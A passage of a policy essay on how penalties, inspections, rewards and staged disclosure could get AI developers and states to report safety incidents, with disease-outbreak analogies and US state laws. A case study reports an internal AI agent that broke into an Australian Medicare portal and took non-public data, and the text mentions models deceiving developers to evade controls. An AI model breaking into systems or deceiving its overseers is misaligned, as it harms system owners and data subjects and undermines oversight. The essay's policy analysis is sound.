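Secret evidence makes the division harder. Governments voting on a halt may see only the conclusion and have to trust the assessors who saw the evidence. Carnegie and Carson give the example of American leaders who might show raw nuclear intelligence to Britain and Australia but also need the votes of countries like Ghana and Estonia. In a vote on halting an AI project, the countries without access would also be hearing from the project's owner that the finding was wrong.

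## Inspections, penalties and rewards for reporting

Mediators and agencies with secure vaults can't help if the party that knows about a problem doesn't report it. Inspections and fines make hiding a problem less attractive, while protection and practical help make reporting it less painful. A short calculation roughly estimates how much of each a regime needs. The numbers in the examples are illustrative unless a source is named.

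### When reporting pays

Suppose a developer's AI agent has broken into somebody else's computers, and only the developer knows. An honest report costs the developer L in investigations, lost customers and tighter rules. If it keeps quiet, it loses nothing unless somebody finds out, which happens with probability p. In that case it loses L anyway, plus a penalty F for hiding the incident. Reporting pays when

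$$p(L+F)\ge L \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad F\ge \frac{L(1-p)}{p}$$

With L = 10 and a chance of discovery p = 0.2, the penalty must be at least 40. Halving L to 5 lowers this minimum to 20, while doubling p to 0.4 instead lowers it to 15.

News may do less damage when it is old, so a concealer whom investigators catch years later might lose only 5 instead of 10. The penalty would then have to rise from 40 to 45 to make up the difference.

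Without a penalty, the condition holds only if discovery is certain. This is a serious problem when the reporter is a country, because an international panel can hardly fine a country. A country that other governments catch lying does lose some of their trust, which is a kind of penalty. Otherwise the panel has to reduce L or offer a reward. With L = 10, p = 0.2 and no penalty, the reward for reporting has to be worth at least 8.

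### False findings

Inspectors sometimes wrongly conclude that an honest reporter has hidden something. If this happens with probability f, an honest reporter's expected loss is L + fF, and the penalty F has to be at least L(1 − p)/(p − f) to deter hiding. False findings therefore raise the required penalty, and the higher penalty increases the harm from each false finding.

This can drive every member out of a voluntary regime. Suppose each country has an incident to report one year in ten, so honest reporting lowers its payoff by an average of 1 a year. The yearly benefit of membership varies evenly across countries from 0 to 10, and p is 0.2.

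| Chance of a false finding | Penalty needed | Honest member's average yearly loss | Countries that join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1.0 | 90% |
| 5% | 53 | 3.7 | 63% |
| 10% | 80 | 9.0 | 10% |

Better detection helps with both problems. If the probability of detection, p, rises to 0.5 while false findings stay at 5%, a penalty of 11 is enough and 84% of countries join. A regime with weak inspections can't make up for them just by threatening larger penalties.

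### When inspectors choose too

The chance of discovery also depends on how often inspectors look, and inspections take money and staff. If every developer reported honestly, inspectors would find nothing and have no reason to keep looking, so developers could gain by hiding incidents. If every developer with an incident hid it, inspectors would look everywhere, and hiding incidents would no longer benefit developers. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. In its equilibrium, inspectors choose at random whether to inspect, and developers with an incident choose at random whether to report it.

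In an example with 100 developers, 20 have had an incident. A developer loses 10 by reporting an incident and 50 if inspectors catch it hiding one. The inspectors lose 2 for each inspection and gain 20 for each hidden incident they find, and an inspection always finds a hidden incident. They are therefore indifferent about inspecting a developer that reports nothing when there is a 10% chance that it is hiding an incident. A developer with an incident is indifferent between reporting and hiding it when there is a 20% chance of an inspection. In equilibrium, about 9 of the 20 developers hide their incidents, so about 89 developers report nothing, and the inspectors visit 20% of them.

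If the penalty rises from 40 to 90, a 10% chance of a visit is enough to make developers indifferent between reporting and hiding an incident. Inspectors therefore visit half as often, and about 9 developers still hide their incidents. Lowering the cost of a visit from 2 to 1 reduces that number to about 4, because inspectors then look harder at smaller suspicions.

Inspectors would do better still if they could commit in advance to visiting slightly more than a fifth of the developers that report nothing, whatever they expect to find. Every developer with an incident would then report it. The visits would cost about 32 a year, whereas in the equilibrium without a commitment, hidden incidents and inspections together cost the inspectors about 178. But the inspectors would find no hidden incidents year after year, and a finance ministry might well conclude that it could cut their budget.

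An agreement may also cap the number of visits. Suppose 30 data centres show unexplained power use, and one of them hosts a training run that its owner should have declared. Three random visits would have a 10% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 23% chance. Moscow proposed three visits and Washington seven in the 1963 test-ban talks. To deter concealment, the penalty has to be nine times what the owner loses by declaring the run honestly if there are three visits, and a little over three times if there are seven.

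### Disease outbreaks

Governments have faced the reporting problem for decades with infectious disease. States must report serious health events to the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of detecting them, according to Think Global Health's *Pandemic Prevention Begins at Home*, but many fear that a report will bring travel and trade restrictions. When Peru reported a cholera outbreak in 1991, its neighbours immediately banned its food. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic's domestic health and productivity costs.

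That example comes from Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, who model a country that has found an outbreak and must decide whether to tell the WHO. The WHO can send medical help but can't punish anyone. Trading partners can punish but don't help, and the two can't coordinate. If partners may also restrict trade with a country that has reported nothing, the country reports its outbreak when

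$$S-R\le (q_0-q_1)\,y$$

Here S is the cost of trade restrictions to the country if it reports the outbreak, and R is their cost if it doesn't. The chance that the outbreak becomes an epidemic is q₀ without medical help and q₁ with it, and y is the harm an epidemic would do to the country.

Suppose a country that reports an outbreak gets help that cuts the chance of an epidemic from 30% to 10%. If an epidemic would cost the country 40, the help is worth 8. If reporting also brings trade restrictions that cost 10, the country keeps quiet. But if its partners would impose restrictions costing 3 as a precaution even without a report, reporting adds only 7 to its losses, and the country reports. Vietnam imposed precautionary restrictions of this kind in 2005, when it banned poultry from 16 countries before any of them had an animal outbreak.

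Precautionary restrictions on countries that have reported nothing can encourage honesty, but restrictions that follow a report discourage it. Precautionary restrictions also hurt countries with nothing to hide, much as false findings do.

Malani and Laxminarayan's more surprising result is that better tests can reduce reporting. Suppose partners impose restrictions that cost the country 10 times the probability they assign to an outbreak, and medical help is worth 8 if the outbreak is real. With a mediocre test, a positive result means an 80% chance of an outbreak, and partners who expect honest reports still see a 20% chance if the country is silent. Reporting a positive result raises the cost of restrictions from 2 to 8, an increase of 6, and brings help worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 on average, so the country reports. With a perfect test, the same partners take silence to mean there is no outbreak,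 so reporting raises the cost from 0 to 10, which is more than the 8 the help is worth. Honest reporting is then no longer an equilibrium, and the country has less reason to run the test at all.

This doesn't always happen, as Malani and Laxminarayan stress, but it suggests that better evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities may not produce franker reports by themselves. A clearer warning would also give regulators and rivals a stronger reason to react.

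Malani and Laxminarayan suggest one remedy that needs no penalty, which is for the WHO to offer to audit how likely a country is to have an outbreak. Countries safer than average would accept the audit to escape precautionary restrictions. Partners would then think worse of the rest, and unraveling could lead most of those to ask for audits too. The audit must reveal a country's true risk, because anyone can fake a negative test. *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2011), the published version of their work, adds that informal sources of news about outbreaks are less likely than better tests to discourage disclosure.

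Meningitis in Africa provides a partial test of the theory. After an outbreak among pilgrims in 1987, Saudi Arabia tightened its vaccination rules for the Hajj, and countries that sent pilgrims had reason to fear that reporting an outbreak would make their citizens targets of those rules. From 1996 an international group supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that could show that weekly cases in the affected districts had passed an epidemic threshold. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) covers 54 African countries. Compared with the earlier trend, the share of countries reporting any cases fell by about 5 percentage points a year under the Hajj rules, then rose by about 6 points a year once a report could bring vaccine. Measles reports showed no similar changes in trend.

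The fall was steepest outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries historically prone to outbreaks. In terms of the reporting condition, not reporting an outbreak was riskier for countries inside the belt, because everyone expected outbreaks there and those countries could hardly pretend to have no meningitis.

The evidence is stronger for the reward than for the deterrent. When the researchers used measles as a control, the vaccine effect held up, but the estimated effect of the Hajj rules shrank to 3.4 points a year and was only marginally significant. The WHO also introduced a standard reporting method at about the time the vaccine scheme began, which could explain part of the rise in reporting. The researchers think it can't explain the whole rise, because better procedures should have mattered most inside the belt, but reporting rose more outside it. They also caution that observational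 data can't prove causation.

Catherine Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* examines how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. It finds that delays came from unwillingness to report as well as from an inability to detect disease, so better laboratories alone may not speed up reports. The WHO also cannot promise that a country will escape punishment for reporting openly. In the 2009 flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak, close to a quarter of states imposed trade or travel barriers against its recommendations, according to Worsnop's *Provoking Barriers* (2017). She argues that the WHO's power to declare an international emergency can itself unintentionally provoke such barriers.

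Like the WHO, an AI panel could respond calmly to an honest report, but it couldn't make regulators, investors or rival governments do the same.

### Deadlines and fines in American law

American states have begun to set fines for AI developers that fail to report safety incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a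 first violation and $3 million for later ones (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*).

If reporting an incident would cost a developer $10 million, a $1 million fine is enough to make it report only if the chance of discovery is at least 91%. If reporting would cost $100,000, a 9% chance is enough. The original New York bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. With a $10 million fine, a 50% chance of discovery would have been enough in the first case. The enacted fines therefore probably won't persuade a company to report its worst incidents unless it expects to be found out or fears other consequences, such as lawsuits or angry customers.

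California's law also reduces L by exempting incident reports from the state's public records act and limiting publication to anonymised summaries, though officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies. It raises p by letting members of the public report incidents, and by forbidding developers to retaliate against employees who work on safety risks and warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because these audits happen every year whatever the auditors expect to find, they are one way to provide the commitment that inspectors in the inspection game lack.

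All of this applies only to incidents that the law covers, and California's definition is narrow. An incident counts if somebody steals or alters a model's weights, or loses control of a model, and this injures or kills people. It also counts if a catastrophic risk comes to pass, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Many near misses therefore fall outside the duty to report, although a panel could learn from them without anyone having been harmed.

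### The Medicare portal breach

A breach in Australia shows what takes up the time between an incident and a report. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister released to parliament in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. Early on 19 June it broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data.

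OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. Australia's prime minister called the delay "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). OpenAI has said it wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026).

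Of the 83 days, up to 54 passed before OpenAI had a record of the incident, and 29 passed afterwards. A 15-day deadline running from 12 August would have brought the email forward by two weeks, and a 72-hour deadline by almost four. Neither deadline would have shortened the period before OpenAI had a record. Probably neither state's law would have applied anyway. Nobody was hurt, so under California's definition the break-in would count only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI to evade its controls. A report under these laws goes to an American state, which has no duty to tell the foreign government whose computers the agent entered.

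New York's 72-hour reporting deadline runs from the moment the developer determines that an incident has occurred (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). A developer that wants to finish its investigation before reporting, as OpenAI did, could argue that it hasn't yet determined that one occurred. A better rule would require a short preliminary notice quickly and a full account later. California's law already allows developers to amend a report.

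A deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident also gives developers a reason not to look for incidents. Suppose reviewing old logs lowers a developer's payoff by 1 and has a 30% chance of turning up an incident that lowers it by another 10 when reported. The review then lowers the payoff by 4 on average, and a developer that skips it breaks no deadline. OpenAI reviewed its logs anyway, after the Hugging Face break-in had made such incidents hard to ignore. Other developers might not, which is an argument for requiring reviews as well as reports.

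The case also shows that outside discovery may be unlikely. By Information Age's account, Services Australia learned of the vulnerability from OpenAI's email and confirmed it only on 15 September. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. A low p would make OpenAI's report good evidence of candour, although several American investigations into the company's other incidents may have raised p by the time it reported.

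Australia's response has since included a taskforce and a rapid review, and the break-in has strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. Other developers will draw conclusions from how far these measures seem to punish the break-in, the delay in reporting it, and the report itself. If a company that reports itself late is treated no better than one that gets caught, the next company has less reason to report.

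### Safe harbour, compensation and shared knowledge

Rewards avoid the need for high penalties, but each has a side effect. A safe harbour protects a developer that reports promptly from some of the legal consequences. If it halves L from 10 to 5, the penalty needed to deter hiding an incident also halves, to 20. But the developer then loses less from an incident, so it has less reason to prevent one. Suppose precautions cost 3 and cut the chance of an incident from 60% to 10%. A developer that reports honestly takes them at L = 10, where they save it 5 on average, but not at L = 5, where they save only 2.5.

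Governments can limit the damage by protecting only developers that took agreed precautions. Careless developers would still lose 10 by reporting, so their penalty for hiding an incident would have to stay at 40. New York offers much weaker protection. Berman and Oberfield explain that a developer can qualify its liability by distinguishing what it controlled from what a third party controlled.

Cash compensation has the opposite problem, because it attracts reports from parties with nothing to report. In the earlier example, a payment of 8 for every reported incident would make honest reporting worthwhile without penalties, but it would equally reward inventing incidents or reporting trivial ones. The meningitis scheme avoided much of this because vaccine is worth most to a country with an outbreak, and because the country had to show that cases had passed the threshold. The equivalent for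 AI would be engineers who help to close a security hole, or early access to other developers' fixes, which are worth little to a company without the problem.

Countries could also share safety knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a technology race in which the leader shares some of its discoveries if the laggard gives up one dangerous line of research. This arrangement is based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers share civilian nuclear technology with countries that renounce the bomb. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and nine have done so, though critics worry that civilian help has also spread weapons technology.

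Stafford and Trager explain why sharing discoveries can get a laggard to stop racing when money can't. If the leader pays the laggard regularly, it will stop paying once the laggard can no longer catch up, and the laggard, foreseeing this, won't agree. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats, which gives the leader a reason to keep the deal. Stafford and Trager find that such deals can survive even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. But when the prize for winning is large, a deal is possible only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

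### Disclosure in instalments

Two rivals can also make what each reports depend on what the other reports. Suppose the United States and China each hold a file of safety incidents. A country that hands over its file loses 10 units of value, mostly from lost secrecy, and the other country gains 15. A swap leaves both 5 better off, but each would do better by taking the other's file and keeping its own, so a one-time swap fails.

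They can instead exchange one-tenth of a file at a time and stop as soon as the other side does. Each round brings each side 0.5. A side that cheats gets 1.5 once and nothing afterwards, so continuing is at least as good as cheating if the chance of another round is at least two in three. Smaller instalments don't change that threshold, but they reduce the honest side's loss to a cheat from 10 to 1. They also allow more frequent rounds. If relations have an even chance of surviving each year, a yearly exchange falls below the threshold and fails, while a monthly one has a 94% chance of reaching the next round and can last.

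Each side still needs to know whether the other has sent everything. A country with no incidents in a given month looks the same as one that is holding back. If each country has no incidents to report in 30% of months, and its rival retaliates at once, the exchange breaks down after about two months on average. Swapping results on a fixed list of tests would avoid this, because an empty reply would be a clear breach. An intermediary could also hold both sides' files and release them only when both have arrived, which removes the risk of going first.

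### Testing together before agreeing

A regime can't set sensible penalties without knowing how often its inspectors would find a hidden incident and how often they would wrongly accuse someone. If one government thinks the probability of detection, p, is 0.1 and another thinks it is 0.4, the first will want a penalty of 90 and the second will think 15 is enough. They can argue for years, because each may prefer the estimate that suits its position.

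Nuclear scientists started work on verification before politicians had agreed on a comprehensive test ban. Daley describes how the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He recommends similar joint tests for AI monitoring, perhaps beginning as parallel national or unofficial exercises, in which government agencies, AI laboratories, chip makers and cloud companies would find out what each monitoring method detects and what information it leaks.

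In a simple exercise, each side would plant mock incidents in its own test facility for the other side's team to find. Estimating p precisely would take a fair number of them. If inspectors find 4 of 20, the best estimate of p is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 44%, and the penalty needed could be anywhere from 13 to 165. If they find 40 of 200, the interval narrows to between 15% and 26%, and the penalty to between 28 and 58.

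Shared results would also make it harder to use doubt as a tactic. Daley wants the parties to agree on the threats beforehand, disclose who pays for the tests and have independent teams repeat them. If a full account would show others how to evade the monitors, a panel could publish only its conclusions and ranges of uncertainty, provided both sides trust it.

The Group of Scientific Experts had twenty years and an existing arms control framework to work in. Daley thinks an AI equivalent would need short cycles that the parties can revise as the technology changes. The tests should also measure detection speed, since a system that finds a forbidden training run only after somebody has trained and copied the model gives governments no warning.
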